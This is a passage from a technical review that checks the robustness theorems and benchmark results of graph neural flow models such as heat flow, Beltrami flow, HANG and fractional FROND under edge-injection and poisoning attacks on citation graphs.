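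The same edge changes the normalised Laplacian of Proposition 1 by only 0.64, so the bound at t = 3 is 3.8, just below 4, and the features change by 1.57. With either Laplacian, the change in the features approaches 2 as t grows, because the clean features stay at ±1 while the attacked ones go to zero. This contradicts the exponential decay in the proof by Song and colleagues.

The correct signs offer little protection. If the attacker adds a second false edge, between papers 2 and 4, paper 2's feature under the unnormalised flow is exp(−12), or about 0.000006, at t = 3. It is still positive, but a readout with a threshold even slightly above zero would misclassify the paper.

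### One edge is not a small perturbation

Proposition 1 describes what happens as ε approaches zero. But the smallest possible attack on an unweighted graph adds or removes one edge, which changes the adjacency matrix by exactly 1 in the spectral norm (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector).

Normalisation gives less weight to edges between nodes with many neighbours. A new edge between nodes with d_i and d_j existing neighbours gets the weight 1/√((d_i + 1)(d_j + 1)), which is 0.01 if both nodes have 99 neighbours, but 0.5 if both have one. The guarantee is therefore weakest for nodes with few neighbours, the nodes that Song and colleagues attack in their experiments.

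Those experiments also use injection attacks, which add new nodes to the graph. Proposition 1 does not directly cover these attacks because it requires every node to have a neighbour, and comparing the clean and attacked graphs means including the injected nodes in the clean graph as isolated nodes. The elementary bound still applies with the unnormalised Laplacian, which doesn't divide by the degree.

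Some recent theorems obtain small perturbations by scaling the graph differently. *On the Convergence and Size Transferability of Continuous-depth Graph Neural Networks* (Yan, Kulick and Tang, 2025) studies graph differential equations on increasingly large graphs of similar structure, and proves that the whole trajectory converges to that of a limiting system with infinitely many nodes. It divides the adjacency matrix by the number of nodes n, so changing one edge changes the matrix by only 1/n, or 0.0004 on Cora. But this scaling shrinks the entire matrix, so the true edges also have little influence. The most connected paper in Cora has 168 neighbours, which means the norm of the scaled matrix is at most 0.06.

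The theorem helps answer Yan and colleagues' question of whether a model trained on a small graph will work on a larger one. On ten datasets, they found that the drop in accuracy correlated strongly with their measure of how much the graphs differed. *Zero-Shot Size Transfer for Neural ODEs on Sparse Random Graphs* (2026) extends the theory to sparse random graphs and accounts for the error from discrete time steps. Neither result covers an attacker who picks the most harmful edges to change.

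### Other networks have the same guarantee

The argument for heat flow also works for networks that have no differential equation. Consider K rounds of averaging with the normalised adjacency matrix Â, as in a GCN without weights or nonlinear functions. The difference between the clean and attacked results is a sum of K terms, each containing Â − Â′ once and otherwise only matrices that never lengthen a vector. Hence

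‖Âᴷ − Â′ᴷ‖ ≤ K‖Â − Â′‖.

The normalised Laplacian is I − Â, so three rounds of averaging have the same bound as heat flow stopped at t = 3. Adding learned weight matrices of norm 1 and the usual nonlinear functions does not change the bound. Proposition 1 therefore gives no reason to expect heat flow to be more robust than a GCN with suitably limited weights.

Recent work on generative models treats this kind of stability as a general property. *Stable Filters for Generative Modeling of Graph Signals* (2026) assumes that graph filters and GNNs change by an amount of order ε when the graph does, and derives the stability of a continuous flow from this. *Stability of Flow Models for Graph Signals* (2026) does the same for any flow whose vector field is a stable GNN. It assumes that weakly connected parts of the graph change proportionally less than strongly connected ones. An attacker can violate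 this assumption by adding an edge to a paper with a single citation, which is a large proportional change to a weakly connected node.

The bounds are less useful when a network learns its edge weights through attention. Gany and colleagues prove that their bound for the graph attention network is never informative. The bound uses the largest possible change in attention for every node whose neighbourhood has changed, even if the new neighbour receives little attention, so changing a single edge is enough to raise it to the trivial bound. GRAND's weights come from a similar attention mechanism.

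Gany and colleagues obtain a better result for a network that adds up neighbours' vectors without averaging. After deleting 10% of Cora's edges at random, their bound for two layers was 2.5% of the trivial one. But such a network can produce very large outputs on a graph with highly connected nodes, so its trivial bound is large and easier to improve on than the one for heat flow, which never lengthens the feature vectors.

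The norm of the change in edges is also a poor measure of harm, because the harm depends on which features the edges connect as well as on the size of the change. When Gany and colleagues deleted 10% of the edges in Cora in different ways, the attack designed to reduce accuracy had the smallest norm, 3.77, compared with 4.23 for random deletion. *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) develops a theory that accounts for the distribution of the features, and uses it to choose the edges expected to change the network's output most.

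### Slowing diffusion across sharp differences

Song and colleagues also propose two flows, mean curvature flow and Beltrami flow, that weaken edges between nodes with different features. In heat flow, a false edge has a larger effect the more the features at its two ends differ, so a citation to an unrelated paper does the most damage. The two proposed flows have counterparts in image processing that smooth out noise but keep the outlines of objects sharp.

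Let g_i be the square root of the sum of squared feature differences across all edges of node i. It is large where a node disagrees with its neighbours. With edge weights w_ij, and leaving out factors for the degrees, mean curvature flow is

dx_i/dt = ½ Σ_j w_ij (1/g_i + 1/g_j)(x_j − x_i),

and Beltrami flow divides the right side by g_i once more. Suppose a false edge joins two nodes whose features differ by d, and this difference dominates both g_i and g_j. The edge then pulls at a rate of d in heat flow, 1 in mean curvature flow and 1/d in Beltrami flow. At d = 4 the rates are 4, 1 and 0.25. An attacker who makes an injected node more extreme gains influence in heat flow and loses it in Beltrami flow.

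The model that Song and colleagues implement, which later papers call GraphBel, differs from this formula. Its equation is

dX/dt = (A(X) ⊙ B(X) − Ψ(X))X.

A(X) is the attention matrix, ⊙ multiplies matching entries, and Ψ(X) is a diagonal matrix containing the row sums of A(X) ⊙ B(X). For Beltrami flow, B(X) is a softmax of 1/g_i² + 1/(g_i g_j). If the softmax runs over each node's neighbours, as it does for attention, the first term is the same for all of them and cancels. Strong disagreement with its neighbours therefore no longer slows a node down. The node only gives less weight to neighbours that disagree strongly with their own neighbours.

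For example, suppose a target paper has the feature 1 and a genuine neighbour with the feature 0.9, and an attacker attaches a new node with the feature −1. B(X) gives the new node 0.9% of the weight. But one more edge, between the new node and the genuine neighbour, removes almost all of this protection. The genuine neighbour then has a large disagreement too, and the new node's share rises to 48%.

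Song and colleagues also apply spectral normalisation to the two learned matrices that produce the attention scores, dividing each matrix by its largest singular value so that it cannot lengthen a vector. This keeps attention from becoming almost uniform over many solver steps and limits how sharply the scores change when features are altered. The limit also depends on the size of the features, because each score is a product of two feature vectors.

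For the attention, mean curvature and Beltrami versions, Song and colleagues prove only bounded-input, bounded-output (BIBO) stability, which doesn't guarantee that the classes stay apart. A further lemma lets the Laplacian vary with time, but it assumes that all features decay exponentially to zero, which is false even for a constant graph Laplacian. Song and colleagues leave the case in which the Laplacian depends on the features to future work.

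### Accuracy under injected nodes

Song and colleagues follow the Graph Robustness Benchmark (GRB), a standard set of graphs and attack rules published in 2021. They test on the nodes with the fewest neighbours, labelled "easy" in GRB because they are the easiest to attack, and exclude these nodes from training. They run SPEIT and TDGIA as black-box attacks, with an ordinary GCN as the substitute network. The attacker can inject 50 nodes and 50 edges on Cora and Citeseer, and 300 of each on Pubmed, so an injected node has about one edge on average.

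Most of the flow models have three layers, each with a linear map followed by a flow up to T = 1. On Cora, the mean curvature and Beltrami models have four layers. The GRAND model differs from the original, which has only one flow and performed poorly in this setting.

The table shows the percentage of test nodes each model classified correctly. APPNP is an earlier network that repeatedly averages predictions over the graph while mixing each node's own prediction back in. GNNGuard is a defence that removes or weakens edges between nodes with dissimilar features before each GCN layer.

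| Model | Cora, no attack | Cora, SPEIT | Cora, TDGIA | Citeseer, SPEIT | Pubmed, SPEIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 79.7 | 38.1 | 35.6 | 26.0 | 40.9 |
| APPNP | 83.1 | 36.8 | 60.5 | 22.2 | 77.6 |
| Heat flow | 78.9 | 38.7 | 60.3 | 23.0 | 40.8 |
| GRAND | 74.9 | 55.7 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 39.4 |
| Mean curvature flow | 76.0 | 60.7 | 62.0 | 65.4 | 87.1 |
| Beltrami flow | 75.9 | 61.9 | 62.8 | 66.5 | 86.7 |
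| GNNGuard | 79.4 | 78.5 | 78.9 | 69.7 | 84.4 |
| GNNGuard with Beltrami flow | 73.0 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 69.9 | 87.7 |

SPEIT defeats heat flow, the model Proposition 1 covers, on all three graphs. Under stronger versions of the attack on Cora, several other networks score exactly 35.82% in every run, which suggests that they assign all test nodes to one class. The corresponding scores are 19.75% on Citeseer and 39.22% on Pubmed. Heat flow is at most about three percentage points above these scores.

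Song and colleagues nevertheless find plain heat flow somewhat more robust than conventional GNNs. The TDGIA results on Cora support this when heat flow is compared with GAT, but APPNP does equally well without a differential equation. On Pubmed, APPNP loses no accuracy under either attack, while heat flow loses about half its accuracy.

The mean curvature and Beltrami models are far more robust, and not only on the citation graphs. On a network of academic co-authors, the SPEIT attack reduced the heat flow model's accuracy from 92.9% to 34.2%, but the Beltrami model's only from 95.8% to 95.1%. On a graph of Amazon computer products, however, the Beltrami model scored 84.9%, slightly below the 86.4% of the Graph Isomorphism Network, a conventional GNN.

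The Lipschitz constraint explains only a small part of the gain. Under SPEIT, the four-layer Beltrami model classified 61.9% of Cora's test nodes correctly with spectral normalisation and 56.8% without it. For models with one to three layers, the difference was between one and five percentage points.

### Edge preservation or slower mixing?

Song and colleagues attribute the new flows' robustness to preserving sharp differences, but another of their experiments makes this explanation doubtful. They tested a family of flows in which a number p controls how large differences affect diffusion. Mean curvature flow has p = 1 and heat flow has p = 2, while p = 3 and p = 4 speed up diffusion across sharp differences. If preserving sharp differences were the cause, accuracy under attack should fall steadily as p grows.

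On Citeseer under the SPEIT attack, accuracy was 65.4% for the model with p = 1, 63.8% with p = 3 and 62.4% with p = 4. GRAND, which has p = 2, reached only 39.9%, and plain heat flow 23.0%. These results don't fit Song and colleagues' conclusion that robustness decreases as p increases. The flows with p = 3 and p = 4 should be the most vulnerable to dissimilar neighbours, yet they were much more robust than the heat flows.

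A simpler explanation is that the new models mix features more slowly. The mean curvature and Beltrami models multiply GRAND's attention weights by a second set that also sums to 1 at each node, so the resulting weights have a smaller total. For a node with k neighbours and equal attention, that total is 1/k, whatever the second set of weights is. If its neighbours stayed fixed, a node with four neighbours would close 63% of the gap to their average by T = 1 in GRAND, but 22% in the Beltrami model. The models with p = 3 and p = 4 would also mix more slowly if they are built the same way.

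Another result fits this explanation. Song and colleagues gave heat flow a single learned constant that controls the rate of diffusion on all edges. On Citeseer under the SPEIT attack, accuracy rose from 23.0% to 54.6%. If the constant multiplies the whole Laplacian, changing it is equivalent to changing the integration time t, so a smaller constant gives a smaller bound t‖L − L′‖. The theorem still applies to this version of heat flow because its weights are constant, unlike those of the Beltrami model.

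Song and colleagues also altered existing edges at random. With 80% of Cora's edges changed and 80% of the nodes' features moved by up to 0.01, the Beltrami model was still 72.3% accurate, less than four points below its clean accuracy. When the features could move by up to 0.1, accuracy fell to 40.3%. Since the model stayed accurate with most of its edges changed, it probably relies mainly on the words in each paper. That would make it hard to attack through edges, but it would also gain less from genuine citations, which may be why it is seven points less accurate than APPNP on the clean Cora graph.

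### Removing edges and attacking the flow directly

On Cora, GNNGuard is more robust than any of the flows. Song and colleagues combined the two approaches by replacing the GCN layers in GNNGuard with Beltrami flow. On Cora under SPEIT, this raised the flow's accuracy from 61.9% to 73.0%, still below the original GNNGuard's 78.5%. Deleting suspicious edges therefore contributed more to robustness on this dataset than the choice of flow. The combination was 3.3 points more accurate than the original GNNGuard on Pubmed and about equal to it on Citeseer.

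In an appendix, Song and colleagues run the attacks directly on each target model. On Cora, accuracy under the white-box SPEIT attack was 19.2% for GAT, 49.0% for Beltrami flow, 71.9% for the combination and 80.2% for GNNGuard. GNNGuard beat both of their models on Cora and Citeseer, although they state that their model outperforms the baselines here. On Pubmed, Beltrami flow kept 85.1% accuracy, slightly more than GNNGuard.

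GNNGuard scored 80.2% under the white-box attack and 79.4% without an attack, so the attack did not lower its score. That could reflect a strong defence or an attack that cannot account for the step that deletes edges. The white-box figures for Beltrami flow may also be too high, since the attack was not designed around its weighting, and later studies reported lower scores for GraphBel.

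## Does conserving energy make the features harder to attack?

In heat flow, the node features of a connected graph drift towards a single vector, so the classes move closer together and smaller changes to the input can flip a prediction. A frictionless pendulum never comes to rest because its energy stays constant. Zhao and colleagues built a graph neural flow that conserves energy in the same way, and it stayed accurate under attacks that made GRAND far less accurate. The gains are large, but it is doubtful that conservation causes them.

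### Hamilton's equations

Hamiltonian mechanics describes an object by its position q and its momentum p. A single function H(q, p), called the Hamiltonian, gives the energy of each state and also determines the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p,  dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

For a weight of mass 1 on a spring of stiffness 1, H = ½p² + ½q². The first term is the energy of motion and the second is the energy stored in the spring. The equations become dq/dt = p and dp/dt = −q, so momentum moves the weight and the spring pulls it back. On a plane with axes q and p, the state circles the origin at a constant radius.

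The energy stays constant whatever function H is, because the two equations have opposite signs:

dH/dt = (∂H/∂q)(∂H/∂p) + (∂H/∂p)(−∂H/∂q) = 0.

A designer can therefore use a neural network as H, train it like any other network, and still have a conserved quantity.

### HANG, a flow with a learned energy

Zhao and colleagues call their model HANG, for Hamiltonian graph diffusion. The encoder's output for each node serves as both its initial position and its initial momentum. The energy is

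H = ‖GCN₂(tanh(GCN₁(q, p)))‖.

The first graph convolution mixes the positions and momenta of neighbouring nodes. Tanh maps the results into the range from −1 to 1, and the second convolution reduces them to one number per node. The norm combines these numbers into a single energy for the whole graph. The solver integrates Hamilton's equations up to time T = 3, and the readout uses only the positions q(T).

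The edges affect the features only through H. The derivative of H at a node depends on nodes up to four edges away, because information passes through both convolutions to reach H and the derivative passes back through both. Computing the derivative takes time. On Cora, HANG took 17.2 milliseconds to make its predictions, compared with 2.3 for GRAND and 3.9 for a GCN.

### Does constant energy keep the features bounded?

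Theorem 2 in the 2023 paper states that the energy H stays constant along every trajectory. The theorem also states that the features stay bounded, in the bounded-input, bounded-output (BIBO) sense, if H is bounded for bounded inputs and grows without limit as the state does. Under these conditions the state can't grow without limit, because its energy would have to grow too.

HANG doesn't meet the second condition. Because tanh never exceeds 1, H has an upper bound that depends only on the graph and the learned weights, however large the features become. Zhao and colleagues claim in their text that HANG is BIBO stable, but their summary table lists it as not BIBO stable, which is right as far as this theorem goes.

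A different argument does limit the features up to a fixed time. The norm and tanh never magnify a change, and neither does the normalised adjacency matrix, so the gradient of H is never longer than s = ‖W₁‖‖W₂‖, the product of the norms of the two weight matrices. Hamilton's equations rearrange the entries of this gradient and change some signs, which leaves its length the same. The state of the whole graph therefore moves at a speed of at most s, before and after an attack, and the gap E between the two states satisfies

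‖E(T)‖ ≤ ‖E(0)‖ + 2sT.

The bound holds for any change of edges, and it also holds for Euler's method. But it doesn't depend on conservation, and it is weak for a model that relies heavily on the graph. For each of Cora's 2,708 nodes to move a distance of 1 by T = 3, s must be at least 17, and the bound then allows an attack to move every node twice that distance.

### HANG-quad and the Lagrange–Dirichlet theorem

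HANG has no guarantee of Lyapunov stability, so Zhao and colleagues also propose HANG-quad, whose energy has two separate parts:

H = T(q, p) + U(q).

Here T is the kinetic energy, not the integration time. It is the sum of the squared lengths of the neighbour-averaged momenta, plus a small multiple λ of the squared lengths of the momenta themselves. U is the potential energy, which depends only on the positions.

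By the Lagrange–Dirichlet theorem, an equilibrium is Lyapunov stable if its position is a strict local minimum of U and T is a positive definite quadratic function of p. Such a minimum is like the bottom of a bowl. A state that starts nearby with little momentum can't climb out because it has too little energy and its energy is conserved.

A potential such as U = ‖q‖ has only one minimum, so the features of different classes can't stay near different minima. Zhao and colleagues consider U = ‖sin(q)‖, which has many minima, but find it too restrictive. Instead, they pass the positions q through a graph attention layer, apply the sine and take the norm.

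This choice doesn't make the theorem apply to the network's actual starting points. Every equilibrium of HANG-quad has zero momentum, but the network starts with momentum equal to position, so it can start near an equilibrium only if all its features are close to zero. The guarantee doesn't cover the minima away from zero, which could have kept the classes apart.

### GraphCON, a graph of coupled oscillators

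A related conservative model came a year earlier from Rusch, Chamberlain and colleagues (2022), in *Graph-Coupled Oscillator Networks*. Their model, GraphCON, gives each node's features X a velocity Y and lets the neighbours determine the acceleration:

dX/dt = Y,  dY/dt = σ(F(X)) − γX − αY.

F is an ordinary GNN layer, σ is a nonlinear function, γ controls the oscillation frequency and α is the damping. Rusch and colleagues designed GraphCON to counter over-smoothing. A state where all nodes have the same features is still an equilibrium, but they prove that, under certain conditions on σ and α, nearby states don't approach it exponentially fast.

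GraphCON conserves energy only in a special case, with no damping, γ = 1, σ equal to the identity and fixed, symmetric edge weights A_ij whose rows sum to 1. Counting each edge once, the conserved quantity is

Σ_i ‖Y_i‖² + Σ_edges A_ij ‖X_i − X_j‖².

The second sum is a weighted form of the Dirichlet energy, which measures how much neighbours differ. GraphCON does not conserve this energy, contrary to what Zhao and colleagues write, because its oscillators constantly exchange it for energy of motion. HANG's equations reproduce this case of GraphCON if H contains the energy of motion as well as the Dirichlet energy. Zhao and colleagues instead describe GraphCON as the case of HANG in which H is the Dirichlet energy, but an H that depends only on q gives dq/dt = 0, so the features would never move.

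The energy is no longer constant when σ is nonlinear or the attention weights change over time. It may then grow without limit, so Rusch and colleagues add damping. GraphCON's results under attack are therefore weak evidence about whether conserving energy makes the features harder to attack.

Even in the special case, conserving energy doesn't keep a node in its class. Suppose two papers cite only each other and start at rest with features 1 and −1. Their features follow cos(√2·t) and −cos(√2·t), so they have exchanged values at about t = 2.2.

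The oscillators can also magnify a perturbation that heat flow leaves unchanged. If each node's initial velocity equals its feature, an attacker who lowers every feature by 0.2 also lowers every initial velocity by 0.2. The springs between neighbours exert no extra force when all nodes shift together, so the shift grows from 0.2 to 0.8 by t = 3.

### Constant energy on diverging paths

A Hamiltonian with only one position and one momentum shows how a small perturbation can grow. Let

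H = (q² + p²)²/4.

Each state circles the origin at a rate equal to the square of its radius. The clean state starts at q = 1, p = 0, and the attacker moves it to q = 1.1. The energies of the clean and attacked states stay constant at 0.25 and 0.37, but the clean state rotates at a rate of 1 and the attacked state at 1.21. The distance between them grows from 0.1 to 0.66 by t = 3. At t = 15 they are on opposite sides of the origin, with q = −0.76 and q = 0.84, so a readout based on the sign of q puts them in different classes. If the attacker had moved the state to q = 1.5, the two would have been on opposite sides at t = 2.5, within the integration time of HANG.

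With H = (q² + p²)/2, all states rotate at the same rate, so the gap never changes. Both flows conserve energy exactly, so conservation can't explain why only the second is robust to feature attacks.

No Hamiltonian flow can be strictly contractive. Its Jacobian has trace zero, because each second derivative ∂²H/∂q∂p on the diagonal appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian's symmetric part therefore add up to zero, so the largest can't be negative. The contraction constant μ is zero only if the flow preserves all distances, as the second flow does. Otherwise the flow stretches some perturbations, and an attacker can look for those, though some of the growth may end up in the momenta, which the readout ignores.

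### A false citation changes the energy

The theorem also does not compare a clean graph with one whose edges have been altered. Each flow conserves its own energy, H on the clean graph and H′ on the altered one.

Take the earlier heat-flow example, in which two pairs of papers have the features (1, 1, −1, −1), and let springs connect papers that cite each other:

H = ½ Σ_i p_i² + ½ Σ_edges (q_i − q_j)².

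If the papers start at rest, the energy before the attack is zero and the features don't change. The attacker's false edge between papers 2 and 3 adds a stretched spring, which raises the energy to 2. By t = 3 the features are (−0.95, 0.04, −0.04, 0.95), and papers 1 and 4 have the wrong sign. Heat flow with the same false edge left all four signs correct at that time. If the momenta instead start equal to the features, as in HANG, papers 1 and 4 still have the correct signs at t = 3 but switch to the wrong ones before t = 3.5.

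Kolmogorov–Arnold–Moser (KAM) theory, which Zhao and colleagues mention in their list of limitations, is more relevant. It shows that in certain Hamiltonian systems, many regular orbits survive a small change to H in a slightly deformed shape. They suggest that building this theory into the model might improve its robustness but would be difficult with so many dimensions. Even then, two states on almost identical orbits could be far apart at time T, and the prediction depends on where the state is at that time.

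### The explanation for HANG's robustness

Zhao and colleagues argue informally that H constrains the whole graph, while attacks usually target small regions, so the whole system would absorb local perturbations. An attacker would have to alter the trajectories of some nodes while keeping the total energy constant, and they consider this very hard to do without causing inconsistencies elsewhere. They also say that each node's energy is preserved, so nodes with different feature norms stay apart. Their evidence is a plot of the feature norms of two nodes from different classes. The norms approach each other in GRAND but stay apart in HANG, both before and after an injection attack.

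The argument relies too heavily on one conserved number. With 64 positions and 64 momenta per node, the state of Cora consists of 346,624 numbers, and constant energy places a single constraint on them. Any attack satisfies that constraint automatically, because Hamilton's equations conserve energy from any starting point. Each node's energy can also change while the total stays constant. Rusch and colleagues describe the energy in their conservative case as being redistributed among the nodes.

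One experiment suggests that exact conservation matters little. Euler's method with steps of length 1 does not conserve energy, but symplectic Euler, a variant designed for Hamiltonian systems, keeps it nearly constant when the steps are small enough. On Citeseer under the PGD injection attack, HANG's accuracy was 72.3% with Euler's method, 70.6% with symplectic Euler and 73.6% with dopri5, a more accurate solver that adapts its step size. The solver made equally little difference under the other two attacks.

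The saturation of tanh may be more important. In GRAND with fixed weights, an injected node pulls harder the more its features differ from those of its neighbours. In HANG, extreme features push tanh to where it is almost flat, so they add little to the motion. But this doesn't explain the results for HANG-quad, whose energy of motion has no such limit. With an Euler step of length 1, its features first change from q to

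q + 2(AᵀA + λI)q,

where A contains the attention weights. This resembles an ordinary residual graph convolution, through which injected nodes can act directly. Why the trained model resists them remains unexplained.

### Accuracy under injected nodes

In the main experiments, Zhao and colleagues use 60% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. All flows use the same solver and integration time as HANG, and the other networks have three layers.

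The table gives accuracy on Cora in percent, with up to 60 injected nodes, each with up to 20 edges. GraphBel is the Beltrami model from the 2022 work on diffusion.

| Model | No attack | PGD, black-box | TDGIA, black-box | PGD, white-box | TDGIA, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 88.3 | 35.8 | 33.1 | 35.8 | 33.1 |
| GRAND | 87.5 | 39.7 | 41.8 | 36.0 | 14.7 |
| GraphBel | 86.1 | 40.0 | 39.1 | 37.2 | 15.5 |
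| GraphCON | 86.3 | 42.8 | 43.0 | 42.1 | 19.0 |
| HANG | 87.1 | 78.4 | 79.8 | 67.7 | 64.5 |
| HANG-quad | 79.7 | 79.1 | 79.5 | 78.0 | 77.4 |

HANG is almost as accurate as a GCN on the clean graph and between 1.9 and 2.4 times as accurate under attack. HANG-quad's clean accuracy is about eight points lower, but no attack in the table reduces it by more than 2.3 points. GCN's scores are the same in both settings, probably because the substitute network was also a GCN.

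GraphBel scored far better in its original tests, where it kept 61.9% accuracy on Cora. Those tests used a different attack, SPEIT, and limited the attacker to about one edge per injected node, or roughly 50 edges instead of 1,200.

HANG's advantage is even larger on a graph of computer science co-authors. Under the black-box TDGIA attack, HANG classified 95.4% of the test nodes correctly, compared with 5.1% for GRAND and 3.6% for GCN. On Pubmed, the white-box PGD attack reduced HANG's accuracy from 89.9% to 68.6%, while HANG-quad's fell only from 88.1% to 87.6%.

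The gap was often smaller in two further tests, where the attacks targeted selected nodes. On Amazon's graph of computer products, GraphBel reached 89.3% under black-box PGD, close to HANG's 90.8% and above HANG-quad's 87.5%. On a large graph of arXiv papers, HANG reached 58.3%, GraphCON 53.5% and HANG-quad 53.0%. Under TDGIA on the same graph, however, the two Hamiltonian models scored 66.4% and 61.9%, while GraphCON scored 29.8%.

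On Citeseer, HANG-quad's accuracy was 72.2% under the white-box PGD attack and 71.9% without it. The attack may have failed because its gradients were useless, a problem known as gradient masking, so the result doesn't prove that no harmful inputs exist.

### Poisoned graphs

Under poisoning, HANG has no consistent advantage over GRAND. Zhao and colleagues used ready-made graphs that Metattack had altered, so the attack was not designed around any of their models. With 25% of the edges in Polblogs changed, HANG-quad classified 86.9% of the test blogs correctly, GRAND 67.7%, HANG 65.8% and GCN 49.2%. HANG was slightly ahead of GRAND with 5% of the edges changed but behind it at 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. HANG conserves energy and GRAND, a diffusion model, doesn't, so these results suggest that conserving energy doesn't protect the features against changed edges.

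HANG-quad also beat Pro-GNN, a defence that learns a cleaner graph during training, which scored 63.2%. But HANG-quad's accuracy varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 8.9 points. Polblogs has no node features, so a model has to learn about the blogs from their links. HANG-quad's robustness there therefore can't be explained by it making little use of edges and relying on node features. Its low clean accuracy on Cora, where the features are each paper's words, might suggest that explanation.

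On Pubmed, the same attack hardly affected any of the flows. With the attack at 25%, Pro-GNN was the most accurate at 86.7%, followed by HANG at 85.1%, GRAND at 83.7% and GCN at 75.5%.

The results are mixed under Nettack, which was used to target nodes with more than ten neighbours. With one change per target on Cora, Pro-GNN was 81.8% accurate, GRAND 80.1%, HANG-quad 77.0% and HANG 75.5%. With five changes, HANG-quad was the most accurate at 68.8%, followed by Pro-GNN at 64.3%, HANG at 60.1% and GRAND at 58.0%.

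### Larger attacks

HANG-quad's advantage disappears when the attacker can inject more. The next table gives black-box results on Cora, again in percent.

| Injected nodes, edges each | HANG, PGD | HANG-quad, PGD | HANG, MetaGIA | HANG-quad, MetaGIA | GraphBel, MetaGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80, up to 40 | 75.8 | 78.4 | 74.4 | 78.1 | 33.6 |
| 120, up to 80 | 71.0 | 70.7 | 73.6 | 18.2 | 47.8 |
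| 140, up to 100 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 72.1 | 59.5 | 38.8 |
| 200, up to 160 | 66.0 | 29.6 | 68.4 | 16.7 | 64.4 |

The largest of these attacks can add 32,000 edges, almost six times as many as Cora has. At that level, HANG's accuracy is still about two thirds, while HANG-quad's is below the GCN's 31.2%. Under TDGIA, HANG and HANG-quad both stay above 76% at every budget.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that adding Lyapunov stability helps only against minor perturbations. That would fit a theorem about starting points near an equilibrium, but "minor" understates the size of some attacks that HANG-quad resisted. It kept 76.7% accuracy under PGD with 100 injected nodes of up to 60 edges each, which can more than double the number of edges in the graph.

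The MetaGIA results also rise and fall irregularly as the attack budget grows. GraphBel's accuracy almost doubled between the smallest and the largest budget, and HANG-quad's fell to 18.2%, recovered to 59.5% and fell again. An ideal attacker can't do worse with a larger budget, because it could leave the extra unused. The irregularities show that an attack made for the substitute network transfers unpredictably to other models, so high scores in this test are weak evidence of robustness.

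### Combining HANG with other defences

Adding other defences to HANG removes much of its remaining weakness. On Cora under PGD, GNNGuard raised HANG's accuracy from 78.4% to 86.2% and lowered its accuracy on the clean graph by only 0.6 points. Zhao and colleagues give no score for GNNGuard with an ordinary GCN in the same test, so it is unclear how much of the 86.2% comes from HANG. In the 2022 tests, GNNGuard with a GCN was more robust on Cora than any of the diffusion flows.

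GARNET, which replaces the attacked graph with a simplified, low-rank version, allows a comparison between HANG and GCN. With GARNET and three Nettack changes per target on Cora, HANG scored 80.5% and GCN scored 74.4%. With five changes, they scored 67.8% and 67.0%, so HANG's energy function added less than one percentage point.

Adversarial training, in which the network learns from attacked examples, made a bigger difference than the choice of model in one white-box test. Under PGD on Pubmed, it raised GAT's accuracy from 38.0% to 80.9%, while HANG reached 68.6% without it and 88.9% with it. Against MetaGIA, an attack not used in the training, the adversarially trained HANG scored 88.6% and the adversarially trained GAT 44.4%.

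### Energy functions without strict conservation

Some later graph flows still learn an energy but let it change. *Improving Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Simulators via Hamiltonian Dynamics* (2025) simulates physical systems, most of which lose or gain energy, so it uses port-Hamiltonian equations, which add damping and external forces to Hamilton's equations. The paper attributes the model's stable transmission of information over long distances to the part of the equations that conserves energy. Simon Heilig and colleagues proposed a port-Hamiltonian graph network for long-range transmission at a 2025 conference, and *TANGO* (2025) combines a learned energy with tangential flows.

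Good long-range transmission can be a disadvantage under attack, because a flow that carries genuine information across the graph without loss may carry an attacker's changes just as far. Damping removes the obstacle to contraction by making the trace of the Jacobian negative, so the flow no longer has to stretch some perturbations whenever it shrinks others.

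## Does memory of past states limit the effect of a perturbation?

In the flows described so far, the rate at which the features change depends only on their present values. *Unleashing the Potential of Fractional Calculus in Graph Neural Networks with FROND* (Kang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proposes fractional flows, in which the rate also depends on all earlier values. *Coupling Graph Neural Networks with Fractional Order Continuous Dynamics* (Kang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) argues that this memory limits the effect of attacks. The fractional flows hold up better in most of the paper's tests, but the theorems meant to explain this require conditions that two of the three tested models generally don't meet.

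### A derivative with memory

The Caputo derivative of order β, for β between 0 and 1, is

D^β f(t) = (1/Γ(1 − β)) ∫₀ᵗ (t − τ)^(−β) f′(τ) dτ.

The fractional derivative adds up all earlier rates of change f′(τ) and gives recent ones more weight. At β = 0.5, a change from four time units ago counts half as much as one from one time unit ago. As β approaches 1, earlier changes lose their weight and the result approaches the ordinary derivative f′(t). Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole.

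FROND replaces dX/dt with this derivative, so that D^β X = F(X, A). The vector field F can come from any existing flow. Applied to GRAND, GraphBel and GraphCON, this gives F-GRAND, F-GraphBel and F-GraphCON. The designer chooses β, so the network has no extra weights to learn. Solving for the features gives

X(t) = X(0) + (1/Γ(β)) ∫₀ᵗ (t − τ)^(β−1) F(X(τ), A) dτ.

Each push away from the starting features X(0) therefore fades with time, whereas in an ordinary flow it keeps its full weight.

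For linear GRAND, Kang and colleagues describe the same effect with random walkers that carry features across the graph. In the ordinary flow, a walker stays where it is or moves to a neighbour. With β below 1, it can also jump back to a node it visited earlier, including its starting point. On a strongly connected, aperiodic graph, the features then approach their over-smoothed state at rate t^(−β) instead of exponentially. On Cora, going from 4 to 256 layers lowered linear GRAND's accuracy from 81.3% to 73.4%, while F-GRAND's stayed between 81% and 84%.

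### One step of the solver

The simplest solver for these equations generalises Euler's method. With step size h, the state after k steps is

X(k) = X(0) + (h^β/Γ(β + 1)) Σ_j [(k − j)^β − (k − j − 1)^β] F(X(j), A),

where j runs from 0 to k − 1. For β = 0.5 and h = 1, the third step is

X(3) = X(0) + 0.36 F(X(0)) + 0.47 F(X(1)) + 1.13 F(X(2)).

Euler's method would give all three terms a weight of 1.

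Step k uses all k earlier values of F, so the work per step and the stored history both grow with k. After 64 steps on Cora with 64 features per node, the history contains about 11 million numbers. Kang and colleagues measured 0.98 milliseconds for 4 steps, compared with 0.96 for Euler's method. For 64 steps, the times were 44.5 and 12.2 milliseconds. Keeping only the latest values of F saves time. In a run of 40 steps, keeping the last 15 values gave 83.9% accuracy in 32 milliseconds, and keeping the full history gave 84.8% in 48 milliseconds.

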